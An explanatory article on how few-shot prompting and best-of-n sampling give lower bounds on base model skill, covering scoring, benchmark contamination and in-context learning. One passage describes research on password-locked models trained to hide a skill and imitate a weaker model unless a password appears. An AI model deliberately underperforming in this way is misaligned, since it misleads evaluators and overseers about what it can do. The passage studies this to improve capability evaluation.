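# Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling as lower bounds on base model skill

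## Base models, prompts and how answers are scored

Few-shot prompting and best-of-n sampling are two ways to estimate what a language model can do before anyone has tuned it to follow instructions. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples ("shots") before the question. In best-of-n sampling, the evaluator draws n answers to one question and keeps the one that a selector ranks highest. The selector can be a vote among the answers, a trained scorer, a test suite or the answer key. Neither method changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People usually read the resulting score as a lower bound on skill, because a better prompt or further training might bring out more. Most of the published evidence comes from open models with up to about 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest systems.

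### What pretraining yields

In pretraining, a developer runs a model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The text is mostly web pages, with books, papers, code and a growing share of synthetic material. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, puts the corpus for its latest models at more than 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). What comes out is a function that takes any text $x$ and returns a probability for every token that could follow. The probability of a longer continuation $y$ of $m$ tokens is then a product:

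$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The resulting system continues documents, and nothing in its training objective requires it to answer questions. It is a base model until someone tunes it on instructions, preferences or rewards.

The following word problem illustrates the difference (both the problem and the continuations are invented): "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain?" The answer is 54.

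If the prompt stops at the question mark, a likely continuation is another problem, a set of four answer options or a request for help, because sentences like this one occur in worksheets, exam papers and homework forums. The number 54 is also possible, but it is only one of many plausible continuations.

Adding a line with the single word "Answer:" to the prompt makes a base model more likely to attempt an answer, because most documents with that word in that place continue with something that at least looks like one. It might be "54", a paragraph of working, or a wrong number. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake. They found such passages in the open pretraining corpus of the OLMo 2 models, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model that gives option C and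 then explains why C is incorrect has therefore produced a good continuation of that kind of textbook.

For the few-shot version, the evaluator puts three solved problems first. One might read "Question: A shelf has 5 rows of 8 books and readers borrow 6. How many books remain? Answer: 34", and the other two follow the same layout. The bakery problem comes fourth, and the prompt ends after its "Answer:". Since a short, correct number follows each earlier question, another one is the natural continuation. The model will probably then write a fifth question, so evaluators cut the output at the first line break. OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting common in 2020.

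Chan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the mismatch between the training objective and the test. They argue that because pretraining rewards plausible text, a base model's correct answers are incidental and its wrong answers may not be attempts at all. Correct answers can also mislead. Earlier interpretability work found a circuit that suppresses the name that has already appeared twice in a passage and outputs the remaining one. A similar rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with the valid conclusion, C, without any logical reasoning. The argument is strongest against the bare prompt. When a prompt already contains three correct answers, a correct answer is the plausible continuation, so plausibility and correctness largely coincide, though how closely must be measured case by case.

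### From probabilities to text

A decoding rule turns the model's distribution over next tokens into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, barring small numerical noise in the hardware. It can miss the most probable complete answer, because a probable first token can lead to less probable tokens later.

The alternative is to sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after adjusting the temperature $T$. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature divides those scores before they become probabilities:

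$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token, approaching greedy decoding as $T$ nears zero, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. Suppose that after "Answer:" in the bakery prompt, the model gives 54 a probability of 0.6, 84 (the total before the sale) 0.3, and one other number 0.1. These probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T=2$.

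If the first two probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding outputs 84 every time and scores zero on this problem, while three samples in ten at $T=1$ are correct. Evaluators who sample have to decide how to score several answers to one question. A common practice is to average accuracy over the samples. The K2 Team, an academic group in Abu Dhabi, does this in its report on six open models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), using 32 samples per problem on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 16 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Other evaluators count a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, a measure known as pass@k.

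### Two ways of marking an answer

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can compare probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. The program computes how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable as the model's choice. *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of this. One scores the full text of each answer. The other lists the answers under letters in the prompt and compares only the tokens A, B, C and so on, which is faster. The two versions can select different answers. Full-text scoring multiplies more probabilities together for a longer answer, which lowers its score unless the evaluator corrects for length. Letter scoring avoids this but requires the model to connect each letter with the answer beside it.

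The other way is to let the model write and then read the answer out of the text. A program called an answer extractor looks for, say, the last number in the output and compares it with the answer key. Mathematics and coding tests mostly need this method, since nobody can list every possible solution in advance. It measures something closer to what a user would get, but it adds a source of error, because the model may write the right answer where the extractor does not find it.

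Comparing answer options is easier for a model than writing an answer. The model cannot ramble, change the subject or omit the answer, and random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A model can score high this way even if it almost never produces the answer on its own.

Many evaluators run more than one version of a test and keep the best score. İrsoy and colleagues do this whenever they test a dataset in several ways. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, reports the higher of two probability-scoring results on three of its tests. This is a sensible way to estimate the best a model can do, although the higher of two noisy scores is partly due to luck. It is much less sensible to compare such a score with one that another laboratory obtained from a single version.

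### Kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is any further training of the weights after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only its errors on the response count toward the loss. Many developers then apply preference tuning, which raises the probability of responses that people (or another model) preferred to an alternative.

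Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples answers, the program scores them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs or token probabilities of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can add skills the base model lacked, so a high score afterward is weak evidence that the base model already had the skill.

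Instruction tuning can lower few-shot scores. İrsoy and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of 18 open models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 few-shot datasets of classic language tasks, such as classification and finding an answer in a passage. The base version scored higher for nine of the 18 models. Its largest lead was 3.9 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the largest lead for a tuned version was 2.2 points. These tasks require short answers in a fixed form, and the tuned models' chattiness can hurt their scores, so the result provides little evidence about long mathematical solutions or work with tools.

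### Why anyone measures untuned models

Hardly any products run on base models, but developers test them, mainly to follow a training run and to choose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which to start tuning. The K2 Team tested its models after every stage of late pretraining. Its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, scored 81.3 on the AIME after the first of four stages and 92.5 after the last, and the team chose the last checkpoint as its starting point. However, base scores are an unreliable guide for this choice. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which describes an open recipe for coding models, reports that two measures that take little compute, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text and a long-context coding test, did not reliably predict results after tuning. The recipe's developers put every candidate through the same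 round of supervised fine-tuning and compared the results.

Researchers outside the laboratories more often want to know what later training added. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether tuning makes models invent more references, using three families of open models, each with a base checkpoint and three successive stages of tuning. Closed models were unsuitable because their developers offer no base version for comparison. When only tuned models are available, any difference between two of them may just as well come from their pretraining.

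Safety is a third reason to score base models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" for models that users can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone with the weights can try other prompts, draw thousands of samples or fine-tune the model. A developer who tests only the tuned version before such a release has tested only one of the many ways the weights can be used. A base-model score is one early piece of evidence about what a determined stranger could get the model to do.

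### How untuned is a base model?

Not every developer makes the comparison possible. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, remarks in passing that many companies share only their fine-tuned models these days. Several releases of 2025 and 2026 do include an earlier checkpoint:

- Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance published in August 2025 in two base versions.
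- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which according to the newsletter Interconnects comes with everything from its data to all the models produced along the way.
- Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model of early 2026 from the American company Arcee AI, with two base checkpoints.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which DeepSeek lists at 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token.
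- K2-Horizon, six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, with checkpoints from every stage of training.

So very large base models are available for study, even if most of the studies used smaller ones.

These checkpoints may not be "untuned". Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* says, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." Much of that data is added in midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pretraining and tuning that uses more specialised data, often including text in instruction format. DeepSeek added agentic data, meaning records of models working through tasks with tools, during V4's midtraining.

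Two developers have published base models trained with and without instruction data. Li and colleagues started two runs from the same checkpoint of their 1.9-billion-parameter model and trained each for 50,000 more steps. The runs differed only in that instruction data made up 7% of the training mix in one. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), the model card for the version without synthetic instruction data, gives scores for both ByteDance models but not the amount of instruction data used to train the other version.

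| Test | Li and colleagues, without | with | ByteDance Seed, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.75 | 51.21 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | – | – | 61.3 | 81.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20 | 18.29 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 63.21 | 57.80 | – | – |
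| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | – | – | 35.2 | 31.7 |

In the small model, a 7% share more than doubled the score on word problems. In the larger model, scores on most of the tests shown here barely changed, but the score rose by 20 points on competition mathematics and fell slightly on hard science questions. Neither comparison can separate new skill from task familiarity (being more used to the format and kind of question). Li and colleagues speak of inflated benchmark scores. That may well be right for the small model, which previously solved one word problem in eight, but worked solutions in the instruction data could also have taught it some arithmetic.

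Before any dedicated tuning, and with no examples in the prompt, the largest K2-Horizon model averaged 92.1 on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Four tuned models of broadly similar size scored between 91.4 and 94.3. The K2 Team warns against comparing its checkpoints directly with other developers' models, because the checkpoints have an advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against fully tuned ones.

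Using an earlier checkpoint helps only in part. According to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a snapshot taken 10 trillion tokens into training, before any instruction data was added. The other base checkpoint was trained on 17 trillion tokens and went through a final phase of falling learning rates, so a gap in scores between the two combines the effects of instruction data, more training and the falling learning rates. Li and colleagues found that the final phase sharply improved scores even when it used only natural text. K2-Horizon's pretraining itself included some instruction-style data, so even a checkpoint from before midtraining was exposed to it.

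For most models, outsiders cannot check whether the pretraining data included instruction data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the pretraining documentation of 41 releases or groups of releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 that offered open weights without the fuller training materials, none met the criterion for reporting which kinds of text made up the corpus. Only three of the 14 that did share those materials met it. So when a newer base model beats an older one on the same few-shot test, some of the difference may come from instruction data that nobody outside the company can see.

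## What a score is a lower bound on

A score of 40% describes one procedure applied to one model. Calling it a lower bound compares it with a larger quantity that nobody has measured, so that quantity needs a definition. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) define one for training in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Given a starting checkpoint, a set of allowed training procedures and a budget, the checkpoint's reachability is the highest expected score that any of those procedures attains within the budget.

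The definition works equally well if the procedures include prompts and sampling schemes. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of allowed procedures, $B$ the budget (of computing, examples or human effort) and $J_B(a)$ the score that procedure $a$ obtains within the budget. The model's skill at the task, relative to $\mathcal{C}$ and $B$, is then

$$S_B(\mathcal{C}) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}[J_B(a)]$$

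Here sup is the least upper bound, in practice the highest value, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the task's questions and any randomness in sampling or training.

If a particular few-shot prompt $a_0$ belongs to the class, its expected score cannot exceed the highest in the class, so $\mathbb{E}[J_B(a_0)] \le S_B(\mathcal{C})$. That is the whole proof of the lower bound. Adding procedures to a class cannot reduce its maximum either, so skill stays level or rises as the class widens:

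- one fixed prompt
- any prompt
- any prompt, plus sampling and a selector
- all of these, plus light training on, say, a few hundred examples
- all of these, plus any training at all

Suppose a three-example prompt solves 40% of word problems like the bakery one and a better prompt solves 55%. Then 55% is a lower bound on the best score that any prompt can achieve, and on the best score for every wider class of methods, but not on the score of the three-example prompt.

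At the wide end, the quantity is no longer informative about the base model, because enough training could teach the model almost anything. Mao and colleagues therefore treat the limits on budget and supervision as part of the measurement. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line for prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having a capability if it shows that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

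The score is a lower bound on what the best procedure in the class can achieve, so a particular fine-tuning run may still do worse than the untuned model. Mao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with random rewards on twelve midtraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The average change in arithmetic accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8. A loss does not refute the lower bound as long as the class includes leaving the model unchanged. If every allowed procedure changes the weights, the untuned score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

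A measured score is also an estimate of the expected score. A score of 70% on 500 independent questions has a standard error of about two points, so a cautious evaluator would set the lower bound nearer 66%.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average rather than maximum performance. It counts a capability as present only if performance, averaged over questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. If one prompt in ten scores 70% and the rest score 10%, the average is 16%, so the good prompt's score is not a lower bound on the average. The average probably better predicts what people get when they type a question in their own words, while the maximum is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what someone could get after searching for a good prompt.

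### Usable answers and rare ones

Few-shot accuracy and pass@k are lower bounds on different things. Few-shot accuracy is a lower bound on usable performance. If a base model with a fixed few-shot prompt answers 40% of word problems correctly at the first attempt, anyone who copies the prompt can expect about 40% on similar problems.

Pass@k assumes a selector that recognises the right answer. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, independent sampling gives

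$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample is correct with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one of $k = 100$ independent samples is correct is 63%. A user without an answer key gets one correct answer per hundred samples, on average, and can't tell which it is. So pass@100 is a lower bound on how often 100 samples include a correct answer. Users can achieve that performance in practice only if they can check the answers, as a programmer can with a thorough test suite.

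*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws the same distinction with two thresholds on $p$. Below the lower threshold, which is near zero, the model effectively cannot produce a correct answer with its current parameters. Above the upper threshold, which is much higher, it solves the task reliably rather than by luck. A question with $p = 1\%$ falls between the two, but a large $k$ can make it look solved.

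Whether pass@k is also a lower bound on performance after reinforcement learning depends on the model and the training, which might turn a rare success into a reliable one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found both outcomes in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They generated new arithmetic problems, rewarded models for getting close to the correct value, and compared the results with the best of 16 samples from before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its best-of-16 score, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model, did not, even with correct rewards.

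### What has to be true

A score supports a claim about skill only under certain premises. When one of them fails, a weaker claim usually survives.

| Premise | If it fails, the score is still a lower bound on |
|---|---|
| The model had not memorised the test questions | accuracy on those same questions, but not on new ones |
| The prompt did not teach the skill | what the model does when its prompt contains the same help |
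| The evaluator did not choose the procedure on the test questions | nothing until the evaluator reruns the chosen procedure on fresh questions |
| The selector did not supply the answer | how often a correct answer lies within n samples |
| The successes were not luck | nothing, except for the margin over what guessing would score |

Two imaginary test-takers, both adapted from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), illustrate these failures. The paper gives a philosophical account of what evaluators mean when they say that a model can do something. Its character Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has seen all the vases before and memorised the labels. The equivalent in an exam is a student with a crib sheet, who scores 100% on her first attempt, without luck or a selector, and will do it again if the teacher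 reuses the exam.

Only the premise about memorisation fails here. The definition takes an expectation over all the questions in the task, but her result is an average over questions whose answers she already has, so it no longer estimates that expectation. The result still has some practical value, because a model that has memorised a standard set of questions is useful to anyone who asks exactly those questions. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that a person who only ever sees vases he has memorised may count as able to detect forgeries in that setting.

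The other test-taker is UNIFORM, a text generator that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. Suppose it outputs only two-digit strings from 00 to 99, and add a checker that holds the answer key. UNIFORM produces 54, the answer to the bakery problem, once in 100 attempts on average, so its pass@500 is above 99%. Because all the skill is in the checker, the bound reduces to the true but useless statement that 500 random two-digit strings usually include the right one.

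An evaluator can correct for lucky guesses by giving a random guesser the same number of attempts and subtracting its score from the model's. This correction matters less for long answers, because a random guesser is less likely to produce them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing any particular 200-token program in one attempt is one in $10^{1000}$.

Harding and Sharadin also propose a behavioural test for coincidental success. The answer should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model will also output 57 for 24 + 34. The test is harder to apply to memorised questions, because nobody can say exactly how much rewording makes a question new.

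### Memorised test questions

Test questions can enter training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists files scraped from benchmark repositories, blog posts and teaching materials that preserve a problem's structure, instruction data with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, so searching the corpus for exact copies can miss much of it.

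Wu and colleagues looked for memorisation in the models' output instead. They gave a model the first part of problems from public mathematics tests and let it continue. A model that has never seen a problem is very unlikely to reproduce the missing words exactly, and it often lacks the information to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. Given only the first 40%, it still completed 39.2% and correctly answered 41.2%.

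Given 60% of each problem's text, Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4%. The gap in answers exaggerates the difference between the models, because Llama answered only 1.6% of the *complete* problems in this set-up. Completion rates are a fairer comparison, since both base models learned to continue text. As a control, the same Qwen model was given 60% of the text of problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. It completed none of them and answered 2%, so it was not simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

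The AIME results show that an unremarkable score can reflect memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 and five of the 30 from 2025. Given only 40% of each problem, it still got four right for 2024 but none for 2025. Recall could therefore account for all of the 2024 score, whereas the model needed the full questions to get its 2025 score. The ordinary scores don't reveal this difference, though with 30 problems a year the evidence for it is only suggestive.

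Tuning can make contamination from pretraining harder to detect. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed the rest for 43.6% of the problems, while the tuned Qwen3-14B did so for 7.4%. A low completion rate in a tuned model is therefore poor evidence that its pretraining data were clean.

Wu and colleagues also attribute to contamination the fact that Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even under random rewards. Mao and colleagues disagree that contamination is the full explanation, because they saw gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. This dispute doesn't affect the completion rates.

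None of this shows how much of Qwen's 72.2% on the full MATH-500 problems is due to memory. A model can memorise a problem it could also have solved, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be a mistake.

Few-shot prompts can bring out memorised questions if the model keeps generating after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four recent base models do this across 20 benchmarks and searched the output for other test items. They counted an item as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and its question, reference answer and any options or context all matched.

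Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example" in one of the programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

Qin and colleagues then recomputed each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | Average over the 20 benchmarks | With leaked items marked wrong |
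|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last under this rule, but the rule is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked problems that the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.21 to 17.21, but only 19.9% of the items were not leaked, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives about 97% on the unleaked items, compared with 98.6% overall.

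Either the model is good at these tests without memorisation, or it has memorised the remaining items and did not happen to write them out. We cannot tell which from the figures. The adjusted score is best read as a corrected lower bound that treats every leaked item as pure recall. The correction is incomplete, since a model may have memorised items that it never recites, and Qin and colleagues warn that finding no leaks does not prove the data is clean.

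Across a larger group of models, contamination seems to disturb rankings less. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that the effect was mostly uniform, with rare and detectable exceptions. If contamination adds ten points to every score, the ranking is still correct and useful for choosing between models, but every lower bound is ten points too high.

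Contamination can realistically raise a score by ten points. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six whole benchmarks. Average accuracy was 42.47% for the clean model and 53.27% for the contaminated one. The contaminated model scored 40% on AIME 2025 despite having seen every problem three times, so exposure does not guarantee recall.

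Fine-tuning on a small dataset gives a model far more concentrated exposure than a few stray pages among trillions of pretraining tokens, so the effect of ordinary contamination may well be smaller. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), however, reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately planted benchmark data in pretraining corpora. In one experiment, the use of memorized examples to raise test scores increased with model size and with the number of repetitions. Findings from 7-billion-parameter models could therefore understate the problem in the largest ones.

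The most dependable remedy is to test on questions written or generated after the model's training data were collected. This is easy for arithmetic, where Wu and colleagues generated random expressions with up to 20 steps. Graduate-level science requires paying experts to write new questions, which can enter later models' training data once they are published.

### Why failure shows less than success

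If the premises hold, a score of 70% shows that some procedure reaches 70%, and one such example is enough to establish that the skill is present. When one procedure scores 5%, another might still reach 90%, so showing that the skill is absent would require ruling out every procedure in the class, including those nobody has thought of.

A model can also fail for many reasons other than missing skill. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a problem in parsing the answer. A base model may also give a wrong answer without attempting the task.

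Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard outputs that are better explained by something other than an attempt at the task, and judge reliability on the rest. This can reveal a skill that a low score hides. But the resulting percentage is no longer a lower bound on accuracy over all the questions, and it means little if only a handful of outputs remain.

Failure can be strong evidence that a model rarely succeeds under a single procedure. If 1,000 independent samples contain no correct answer, the success probability per sample is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies to one question, with one prompt and one temperature, and no similar calculation covers prompts that nobody has tried.

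To demonstrate the problem, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered most of the hidden skill. These models were artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a few natural failures of elicitation were known. The experiment shows that weights can contain a skill that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but it does not measure how often this happens.

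A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence that a capability is absent, for example that no user could get the model to carry out a serious cyberattack. This requires an *upper* limit on $S_B(\mathcal{C})$, with a class wide enough to cover whatever the recipients might do. If users can only send the model text, the class is prompts, sampling and selection. If the weights are published, the class also includes fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their own prompt-based definition leaves fine-tuning out, and warn that underestimating a model's potential for harm in this way could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions.

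A low prompted score cannot provide that upper limit. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. They trained both with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. One reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

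## What in-context examples do

Before 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of labelled examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights of their new base model, GPT-3, unchanged and varied only the number of solved examples in its prompt.

### The GPT-3 experiments

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt added one solved example, and a few-shot prompt held as many as fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. For most tasks, they drew new examples from the training set for every test question, so a few-shot score averages over many prompts instead of depending on one lucky choice of examples. When a task had separate development questions,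 they used those to choose the number of examples, which avoided tuning on the test questions.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compares GPT-3 with seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, few-shot prompts raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. These prompts laid out the examples as fill-in-the-blank sentences to indicate that one word should follow, because a model that simply continues the passage may go on with any plausible phrase.

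The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with those of fine-tuned models. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks, three of which also appear separately. The baseline for SuperGLUE is BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018. For the three factual tests, the baseline is T5-11B with extra pretraining for question answering.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned baseline | Best fine-tuned score listed |
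|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (picking a cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
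| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.5 | – | 89.1 |

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task, whereas BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 in total. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to overtake BERT-Large on average, but even with 32 it was 17 points behind the best fine-tuned system. Few-shot prompting of the largest model available in 2020 was thus often well short of the state of the art. This shortfall is not an elicitation gap, because the fine-tuned systems were different models and Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompting.

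GPT-3 failed most clearly on WiC, where it scored about 50%, which is chance, and several rewordings of the task did not help. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence implies another, all the smaller versions scored about 33%, which is chance with three options. GPT-3 itself closed almost half the gap between chance and the best known score in the hardest round. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is at a disadvantage when it must compare two passages. That is a reasonable guess, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

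GPT-3 also solved many newly generated problems that it was unlikely to have memorised. It answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, 80.2% of those with three digits and about a quarter of those with four. A search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and the wrong answers often included mistakes such as forgetting to carry a digit. In another test, the model had to recover a word that had random symbols inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8.3% of the time with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% in the few-shot setting.

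The source of these last gains is unclear. GPT-3 might have learned to strip out symbols from the examples in its prompt, or it might already have been able to do so and needed the examples to make the request clear. Brown and colleagues thought it more likely that the model learned such artificial tasks from the prompt. They noted that translation must come from pretraining, since no prompt of that length could teach a language. They left open where most tasks fall between these extremes.

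### Pointing to a task or teaching it

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) names two ways a model can use in-context examples. In task recognition, the examples show the model which task to do, and it then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model uses the examples to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers.

Suppose the prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". The reviews and the two words are enough to identify the task, even if every label is wrong. If the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, only the pairing reveals which reviews get which word. Pan and colleagues express task recognition as an equation for a prompt with $K$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$:

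$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^K) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^K, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^K)$$

If a model makes the same prediction from input-label pairs as it does from the inputs and labels in two separate collections, with no record of which label belongs to which input, then the pairing has no effect on the prediction. An experimenter can therefore test for task recognition by scrambling the labels and checking whether the score changes.

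### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced each correct label in the prompt with one drawn at random. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

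Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from another corpus, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. When the examples didn't alternate inputs and labels, they were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how inputs and answers are laid out, and that the link between input and answer comes from pretraining.

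The size of this effect is in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* notes that some of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. Random labels can't lower accuracy much in those cases, which pulls the average drop toward zero. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examines the question on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In one set-up, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, so it would fall by about 15 points if half the labels were wrong. This rate ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, and it tended to be low on datasets the model could barely do.

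The same paper defines a ratio for how much of the few-shot gain depends on correct labels. With $y_{GT}$ for the score with correct labels, $y_{RL}$ for random labels and $y_{\varnothing}$ for no examples, it is

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{GT} - y_{RL}}{y_{GT} - y_{\varnothing}}$$

Random labels recover a share of the gain equal to one minus this ratio. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured this share on two newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Prompts with two randomly labelled examples recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. This puts the ratio between 0.07 and 0.47, although part of the remaining gap may come from using fewer examples.

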